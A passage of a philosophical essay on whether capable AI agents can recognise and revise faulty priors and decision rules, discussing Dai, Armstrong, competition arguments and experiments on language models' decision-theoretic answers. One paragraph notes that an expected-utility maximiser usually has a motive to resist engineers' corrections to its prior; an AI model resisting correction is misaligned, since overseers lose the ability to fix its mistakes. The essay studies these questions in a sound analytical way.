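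Priors also avoid a problem about motivation that arises for goals. Müller and Cannon discuss a machine that sees that it has the wrong goals but has no motive to act otherwise, and they think anyone who relies on this possibility has a lot to explain. A change of belief needs no separate motive. Someone who comes to accept that one pump in five is worn, and knows nothing else about the pump in front of her, has already changed her confidence that it is worn. But a person can accept a decision rule without being moved to follow it, like the decision theorist who defends causal decision theory in print and still avoids coffee.

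The difficulty is that an agent has to use its present prior to judge which prior is accurate. The mistaken pump-keeper wants an accurate prior and thinks it has one. How much this general wish for accuracy can do for it depends on how much doubt its prior already contains. Suppose it gives a probability q to the hypothesis that one pump in five is worn, and otherwise thinks the figure is one in twenty. Someone offers to sell it a reliable survey before it decides what to do about a single pump. If the survey reports one in five, the agent will switch to replacing the pump after a rattle and gain 0.6. If it reports one in twenty, the agent will keep the pump running, as it would have done anyway. So, for small values of q,

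value of the survey = 0.6 × q

If q is one in ten, the agent would pay up to 0.06 for the survey. If q is zero, it would pay nothing, because it is certain that it would learn nothing from the survey. Wanting to be accurate leads the agent to collect more evidence, which is often all it needs, but it still only conditions on the result.

An agent also judges its decision rule by that same rule. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent that wants to choose well will rewrite itself to take one box if the prediction hasn't been made yet, but will take both boxes if it has, because each is the best choice by its rule. So an agent has a reason to look for better principles, since good ones are useful, but it has no independent way to recognise them unless it has several loosely connected standards.

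### One ability or two?

Dai and Armstrong argued about whether questioning one's decision rule and questioning one's goals are the same ability. They were discussing a draft of Armstrong's paper, which concludes that intelligent machines are very unlikely to converge on the same few goals. Armstrong points out that convergence would require a designer who could build a superintelligence, and who knew about the danger, to fail whenever she tried to give it a goal outside those few. The paper also quotes someone who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

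Dai thought that "very unlikely" was too strong. He considered the minds we can observe or reason about clearly, which he took to be individual humans, animals, theoretical expected-utility maximisers and the narrow AI systems of the time. He had noticed that those able to improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. He didn't count the causal agent that rewrites itself once and is then stuck. The only explanation he could see, other than coincidence, was that one philosophical ability is responsible for both. He left open whether this ability, given enough computing power, would lead every agent to the same goals.

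The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Humans do decision theory and reflect on their principles, and everything else on his list does neither, so he has in effect one positive case. Humans are also the only ones on the list that cook, but nobody would infer that cooking and decision theory depend on a single ability. Decision theory and reflection on one's principles do seem alike, since both are about what one ought to do. But an agent's motives for doing one may differ from its motives for doing the other.

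Armstrong replied to what he took to be the argument behind Dai's view, which was that some decision theories are objectively inferior, so others must be superior, so there may be an objectively best system. He had three objections:

- We know that contradictory systems of axioms in mathematics are inferior to consistent ones, but it doesn't follow that there is a best system of axioms.
- A lot of philosophical progress consists, like mathematical progress, in working out what follows from one's assumptions.
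- All the progress seems to have been in how to make better decisions given a goal, and none of it in how to have better goals.

He still allowed that Dai's argument provided some small evidence for convergence.

These objections weaken the idea that goals converge more than the idea that capable agents can revise their priors and decision rules. An agent can improve on a bad decision rule whether or not a best one exists. If philosophers have made progress on how to decide, at least one kind of capable agent has improved its decision theory by reasoning. Armstrong could consistently accept this, because his thesis was about goals.

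His comparison with mathematics is a stronger challenge, since some people in the history of probability theory came to doubt the whole framework they had been using. If that history had consisted only of working out what people had assumed from the start, a machine with the right assumptions could have repeated it without questioning any of them.

Dai also suggested that philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, and that a perfect philosopher might come to see every goal as arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Another participant answered that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has, while avoiding arbitrary goals does not. This seems right, and a dislike of arbitrary probabilities might have led the agent that never leaves its poor position to question its baseless 95% probability. But the agent would already need this dislike and some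 way of telling which probabilities are arbitrary, and an expected-utility maximiser has neither unless its designers supply them.

Dai's last point was that an agent that would never change its goals for philosophical reasons would never change its decision theory for such reasons either, which might limit what it can achieve. The other participant objected that a causal agent can change its decision theory for purely practical reasons, as it does when it expects to face Newcomb's problem. Dai answered that the rewritten agent still does worse than one with a better theory, because it can't benefit from dealings with agents who lived before the rewrite. Both were right about the causal agent, though it loses little if it rewrites itself early.

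### What would make a principle mistaken

Much of this dispute depends on whether there are facts about which principles are rational. Anyone who expects capable agents in general to correct their foundational principles has to make three assumptions, which resemble the conditions in Häggström's Tall Order:

- Some priors and decision rules are mistaken for any agent that has them, whatever the agent itself thinks.
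- A sufficiently capable agent can discover this by reasoning.
- An agent that discovers it will change.

Someone who thinks a capable agent could remain blind to its mistakes has to reject one of the last two assumptions and keep the first. In the debate about goals, a relativist can reject the first. Müller and Cannon describe a relativist who defends the orthogonality thesis by saying that any goal is as good as any other, so a superintelligence has nothing to find out. They complain that people who warn about AI never state or justify this relativist assumption. The corresponding view about priors is strict subjectivism. A strict subjectivist can't say that the machine in Dai's example can't see its mistake, because she thinks it hasn't made one.

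The first assumption requires more realism in some cases than in others. If leaving would yield a utility of 1 at every step, an agent that stays and gets 0.1 is doing badly by its own utilities. That judgment doesn't require belief in any special facts about rationality.

The halting device is a harder case, because the machine predicts the device's answers almost perfectly. We can call it a mistake to give the oracle hypothesis zero weight only if we say either that beliefs ought to be true even when this makes almost no practical difference, or that it is unreasonable to rule something out without grounds. In Newcomb's problem, a realist thinks one side is right about which choice is rational, while someone who denies that there is any such fact can say only which agents end up richer.

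Even a realist needn't expect every agent to end up with the same principles. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, there is only one resting place. There could also be several, in which case the agent's final goal would depend on its initial one.

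The same applies to priors. An agent that judges priors only by the one it has will have no reason to change it, as long as it is coherent. An agent with several standards may find that its prior conflicts with the others, and keep revising it until it doesn't. A commenter who returned to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* after eight years suggested that human philosophical ideas might be as peculiar to our species as our ethics, while philosophical skills might be nearly universal. If so, capable agents of very different origins could all be able to revise their principles and still disagree about them.

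## Whether the ability comes with intelligence in practice

Even if a highly capable agent could lack philosophical ability, like the machine in Dai's example, such agents might be rare. How rare depends on how agents are made. Evolution made the ones we know best, and companies now make others by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a program to improve its score on some task. If these processes tend to produce philosophical ability along with other skills, most capable agents will have it.

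### Where humans got the ability

Dai suggested that philosophical ability might be almost universal among possible minds, a side effect of evolution, or a matter of luck.

The claim about possible minds is hard to assess because it depends on how one counts them. There are endlessly many expected-utility maximisers that differ only in their priors, and endlessly many variations on the human mind, so neither kind is obviously the exception. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* expected the claim to be true under some conceptions of the space of minds and false under others, and thought we know too little to say which is correct. The claim is easier to test if it covers only minds that evolution or training would produce, but then it needs an explanation of why those processes would produce this ability.

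That humans have the ability is weak evidence against luck, because only creatures that have it would ask where it came from, however rare it was. A better reason to doubt luck is that the ability seems to consist of skills with everyday uses, such as generalising, following an argument, and noticing when a general claim conflicts with a particular case. One commenter made a similar point by parodying Dai's post, writing about "the unreasonable effectiveness of astronomy" and asking what our foraging ancestors could have gained from being able to see distant stars. Someone replied that eyes that can make out predators and obstacles in the dark can see stars too.

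The remaining explanation is that the ability is a side effect, and the commenters had several ideas about what evolution was selecting for instead. The one who returned to the post after eight years thought it was an urge to find simple approximations to things. On this account, people who apply the urge to their own decisions end up with many rules of thumb. Some are specific, such as "chocolate is usually nice", and a few are very general, such as "if I prefer A to B and B to C, I usually prefer A to C". "Philosophy" is our name for the most general ones. A creature that had the same urge but made decisions differently would also have philosophical skills, but would arrive at different ideas.

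Others thought that evolution had selected for skill in argument. One mentioned the theory that people evolved to argue through runaway sexual selection for manipulating others and resisting manipulation, but did not know how to test it. Another thought that minds selected for telling stories and winning political arguments should be able to do philosophy, but not very well, and that this is what we find.

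These accounts lead to different expectations about other agents. If philosophical ability comes from simplifying, it should be widespread, because any agent with limited memory has to simplify. If it comes from arguing with rivals, an agent that never had to persuade anyone might lack it.

The simplifying account explains how people come to describe their principles better than it explains how they find fault with them. Suppose someone has noticed that her preferences usually form a consistent ranking, and then finds that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She could decide that her generalisation was wrong, or that one of her preferences was. An urge to simplify might lead her to keep the generalisation, but it gives her no way to judge whether she should.

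Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, suggests that the ability has a more direct use in coping with situations unlike anything one has learned from. He observes that machine-learning systems tend to respond to such situations confidently and more or less at random. People can sometimes tell that a situation is unfamiliar, feel confused, and start to reason about it. Dai thinks philosophy may be a fully general way to solve problems, but a very slow one, since some questions remain unsettled after thousands of years. This would explain why people mostly use it to find faster methods, such as using philosophy to work out how to do science and then answering scientific questions with science.

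Capability means being able to deal with a wide range of environments, so if Dai is right, the ability helps any capable agent. But a commenter replied that a Bayesian agent with a wide prior could do much the same, and gave the example of a coin that lands heads 1,000 times in a row and then lands tails. Suppose the agent began by giving a probability of one half to "this coin always lands heads", and spread the other half evenly over all possible chances of heads. Seeing the tail raises the probability it gives to tails on the next flip from about one in a million to about one in 500. The agent has abandoned a near certainty and will bet more cautiously, which one could call confusion.

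But it got there by conditioning, which worked only because its prior included coins that sometimes land tails. An agent whose prior allows only the wrong kinds of coin would never become confused in this way. Evolution or training could therefore prepare an agent for many new situations by giving it a wide prior, without giving it a way to notice when all its hypotheses are bad.

The most plausible of Dai's three explanations seems to be that the ability is a side effect of another trait. This explanation fits how slowly and unevenly humans exercise the ability, and it requires no improbable accident. The ability could still be nearly universal if every capable agent needs that trait, but nobody has established which trait it is.

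### The argument from competition

Competition might spread the ability even if it first arose by accident. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with a faulty prior or decision rule does worse than it could.
2. Where agents compete, those that do worse lose resources, customers or offspring to those that do better.
3. Circumstances change, so principles that used to work well can become faulty.
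4. An agent that can repair its principles will keep up with these changes, and one that can't will eventually lose.
5. After enough competition, the agents that remain highly capable will therefore be ones that can repair their principles.

Even a small fault can matter a lot over time. The mistaken pump-keeper gets 8 from each pump on average, while one with the right prior gets 8.6. If the two kinds start out equally common and multiply in proportion to what they get, keepers with the right prior will be about twice as common as mistaken ones after 10 rounds and about 1,400 times as common after 100.

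But neither kind of pump-keeper has revised anything. Competition has removed a bad prior by removing the agents that had it. The argument for revision depends on the changing circumstances in step 3, but an agent with a wide prior can deal with many of those by conditioning. The ability to revise principles is a competitive advantage only where conditioning isn't enough.

The fault may also rarely matter. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system could have stable flaws in its decision-making that lead to obviously irrational choices when an adversary exploits them. He calls such a flaw an Achilles heel if design or training could introduce it, it persists over time, it causes failures in unusual situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. Casper presents this as a hypothesis, which would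 be false if people could rarely or never build systems at or above the human level with such flaws.

If he is right, selection against these flaws could be very weak. A fault that lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6, but only once in every 10,000 decisions, lowers its average payoff by 0.00006 per decision. If examining its principles takes time or computing power worth more than that, the agent does better by leaving them alone. This assumes that the situation stays rare, but a rival that discovers the fault can create the situation repeatedly, so a rare fault could lead to large losses under strong competition.

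Somebody else may be able to repair the fault. A company can notice that its pump-keepers replace too few pumps, and ship the next version with a better prior. Each version can improve on the last, and each machine can be very capable, even though only the engineers can question the prior. This works as long as the engineers can still recognise the machine's mistakes, which gets harder as the machine becomes more capable than they are. The machine also has to let them make the change, and an expected-utility maximiser usually has a motive to resist.

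Competition also can't remove faults that don't affect results. It can remove some bad priors better than the agent itself could. The agent that stays in its poor position for a reward of 0.1 never sees evidence against its prior, but an observer can see that it is doing worse than an agent that left and now gets 1. Results help much less in deciding whether a device is a true halting oracle, because an agent can predict the device's answers almost perfectly without believing that it is one.

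Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, even though they know that one-boxers get more money. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of 100 specialists in the philosophy of language, 25% favoured taking one box and 47% favoured taking both. A trainer who rewarded agents for the money they made would get one-boxers whether or not one-boxing is rational.

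Dai's 2019 essay compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Schmidhuber, that can edit its answer after writing it. The computer has solved a problem once it has written the right answer and will never edit it again, but nobody can tell from the current answer whether more edits are coming. A trainer can't wait for the edits to stop, so she has to reward whatever looks best to her at the time, and the agent learns to produce answers that look good to her. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has discussed this danger on its podcast. If people reject moral conclusions because they seem weird, they could lock in something mediocre.

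Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, also discusses whether philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind skill in coding, mathematics and science. The argument from competition gives some reason to expect a lag, because results in those other fields are much easier to check. It supports the view that capable agents will have principles that work well in the situations they commonly meet, but gives much weaker support for the view that they will be able to repair their other principles.

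### Competence by default

A more hopeful view is that the ability will come with general intelligence whether or not anyone selects for it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for Forethought, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that this is a real possibility, mainly by analogy with evolution. People who solved Newcomb's problem correctly didn't have more children, but evolution selected for a broad faculty of reason, which people then used to discover philosophical truths. Building a superintelligence might require the same sort of general faculty. AI developers also want their systems to think clearly about important subjects, so they will be aiming at philosophical competence more directly than evolution did.

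Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. They think it more likely that such systems would at least get closer to the truth than humans do. They are unsure whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability with it.

Their main reservation is that careful reflection might only make an agent's beliefs more coherent. An agent that started with the wrong beliefs could end up consistent and still mistaken. This is a serious problem for the kind of agent in Dai's example, because its beliefs are coherent from the start, so a push towards coherence would give it no reason to revise them.

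The post replies that humans know many things that coherence alone couldn't have taught them, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not come into existence five minutes ago with every appearance of age. Both hypotheses are consistent and predict the same observations, so conditioning can't change the odds between them. The example is therefore better evidence that humans have a good prior than that they can correct a bad one. An agent that began by favouring the five-minute universe could be as observant as we are and still favour it. To change its mind, it would have to find something wrong with its prior, perhaps that the prior treats an arbitrary starting date as simple.

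Another worry is that some questions might require faculties that humans evolved and AI systems lack. For example, an agent that can't feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that systems trained on human writing pick up many human intuitions, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people could try to build conscious systems. The worry applies more to ethics than to priors and decision rules, since finding a fault in a theory of probability doesn't seem to require feeling pain.

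Dai was less confident in 2019 that a system could learn philosophy by imitating people. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state that affects how one later proposes and evaluates. He thought machine learning might be able to learn to evaluate them. Proposing looked very hard to learn because there were so few training examples, and updating the hidden state looked very hard because nobody can observe it. Language models have since become fairly good at producing arguments. Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. But the hidden state matters more for revising principles than producing arguments does, because a change in how someone evaluates arguments is a change in her standards. A system could learn to write the arguments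 that changed people's standards without changing its own.

*Can AI do philosophy?* also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for choosing between starting points. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuitions, another on simplicity, and a third on fitting the data. The developers would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would then ask the systems that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

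This proposal could settle some questions that no observation bears on directly. A system that favours simple hypotheses will probably forecast well, and the same preference counts against the hypothesis that the universe began five minutes ago. The proposal fails if good reasoning about checkable questions differs from good reasoning about uncheckable ones, or if answering the uncheckable ones depends on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog raises both problems. Two systems could also score identically on every test and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and the scores would then give no reason to prefer either system. The proposal also doesn't require any system to question its own constitution, because the developers make the comparison.

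In a different plan from the same post, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, then the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In another episode of Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. If the first graders share a mistaken principle and reward reasoning that agrees with it, each generation will pass the mistake on to the next.

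### Evidence from language models

Language models are the first agents other than humans that can discuss decision theory, so they provide some evidence about what training produces. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents will do. The set is now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld:

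- 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, and the benchmark's creators think a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%.
- 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answer, so they don't count towards the score.

More capable models tend to sympathise more with evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oesterheld and colleagues first found this correlation, and that Anthropic also found it when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7. Models may see the faults of causal decision theory as they get smarter, but the correlation may also arise because newer models have learned from more text that favours the alternatives, or were trained differently in other ways.

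The attitude questions are also an imperfect measure of a model's own views. Emery Cooper, who has analysed Opus 4.7's answers, describes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but someone could prefer evidential decision theory and still think that no warning was necessary. Cooper found that questions with similar problems accounted for 16 of the model's partly non-evidential responses.

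Models from different companies often give the same answers. In an informal test, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found them unanimous on three puzzles. They took one box in Newcomb's problem, smoked in a case like the one about coffee and the gene, and answered one third in a puzzle about probability and memory loss. The post suggests, among other explanations, that the models learned these positions from their training data. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that agreement between AI systems would be a sign of truth, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. Philosophers have also read much of the same literature, yet they remain divided.

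A model's choices in a game may reveal more about its decision rule than its opinions do. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma once, after telling them how similar the other player was to them on a scale from 0% to 100%. If s is the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and the payoffs are the ones from the earlier example of two copies, an evidential agent would calculate

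EU(cooperate) = s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s

EU(defect) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s

and would cooperate if s was above 75%. A causal agent would defect whatever the score.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often arguing that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at the highest scores. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

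The six models behaved roughly as evidential agents would, but not all of them applied one rule consistently. Some cooperated much less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar, although 20% different and 80% similar mean the same thing. Three of them cooperated even when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. It isn't clear that such a model has a single decision rule, just as it isn't clear that the decision theorist who avoids coffee but tells her friends to drink it has one.

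Training can also change a model's apparent decision rule. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The experimenters gave the model 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

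For each version, the experimenters collected 16 responses at a time. They graded each response by how many points its choice would earn, on average, against the other 15, and trained the model to give more responses like those that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator then meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and a defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors:

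cooperator's grade = (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15 ≈ 0.47

defector's grade = (12 × 2 + 3 × 0)/15 = 1.6

The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, as it does for any mixture of cooperation and defection. But the average falls as cooperation becomes rarer, and reaches 0 if everyone defects.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. The experimenters stress that they designed the training to make the effect easy to produce, that companies are very unlikely to train models on games just like these, and that further training might easily reverse it.

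This is a problem for the argument from competition, which depends on faulty principles losing. The responses competed with one another, and the kind that won leaves everyone with nothing if everyone adopts it. The grades rewarded doing better than the rest of the group, so the training would have favoured defection whichever decision theory is right. A causal decision theorist could say that the training corrected a mistake, but its outcome is not evidence for that.

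Kimi's new view was also oddly inconsistent. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a copy was irrational, up from zero before. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, many of whose users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have been enough for the model to reason its way back to the view that cooperation is rational.

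Language models can clearly discuss rival principles, one of the four abilities distinguished earlier. Kimi's training was a mechanical change, since the experimenters adjusted the model until it gave different answers. None of these tests gave a model the chance to make a self-approved change. A model that recommends taking one box is answering a question, and isn't choosing the rule it will follow from then on.

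It is less clear whether a model can change for an outside reason. In a response from the start of its training, Kimi first concluded that it should slash its price because that was best whatever the other vendor did. It then considered that the other vendor was an identical copy, went back and forth several times, and decided to keep its price unchanged. Both considerations evidently influenced it, so it may have something like the several loosely connected standards that let people use one principle to criticise another. But weighing two considerations in a single case doesn't show that it can find a fault in a rule and give the rule up. A better test would train a model to follow one rule, give it good and bad arguments against that rule, and check whether only the good ones change what it does in unrelated cases. The change would also have to last beyond the conversation.

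### How reliably humans correct themselves

Dai originally asked why humans are as good at philosophy as they are, but he later became more worried about how bad they are at it. By the end of 2025, he was warning in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that understanding what philosophy is and how it works might take several decades or more, judging by progress in comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. He also thought people tend to be overconfident.

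Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies safely, and will need a long time to fix this. Among other flaws, he says humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise it, and are easily misled by plausible-sounding philosophical arguments. He still has some hope, because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time. This is compatible with his view in 2010, since philosophy can make progress over centuries even if most people who try to correct their principles at any given time get it wrong.

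Toby Ord, who wrote a book on risks to humanity's future, was sympathetic in the comments but wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The claim that people are overconfident is easier to make meaningful. Of the 72 philosophers of language who chose a side on Newcomb's problem, 25 chose one box and 47 chose two. If each of them were 90% sure, about 65 should be right, but at most 47 can be, assuming there is a fact about who is right.

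Competition might not favour agents that can revise their principles, because such agents can be misled. An agent that gives up a principle when it hears a good argument may also do so when it hears a clever bad one, which a rival can supply on purpose. The agent that looks after the pumps can't correct its own prior, but nobody can persuade it to abandon a good one either. The ability to revise helps an agent only if it can tell good reasons from bad ones well enough, and a process that selects for results might favour stubbornness in agents that can't.

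Another commenter on Dai's post noted that self-correction often comes from other people, because ideas spread through a large network of people who have different blind spots and point out each other's mistakes. The history of probability theory fits this, since nobody went from having no concept of probability to doubting the universal prior in one lifetime. Humans are our only clear example of philosophical ability, and that ability may belong partly to groups. A single agent, however capable, might then lack much of it. Copying the agent many times wouldn't necessarily help, because the copies would start with the same blind spots.
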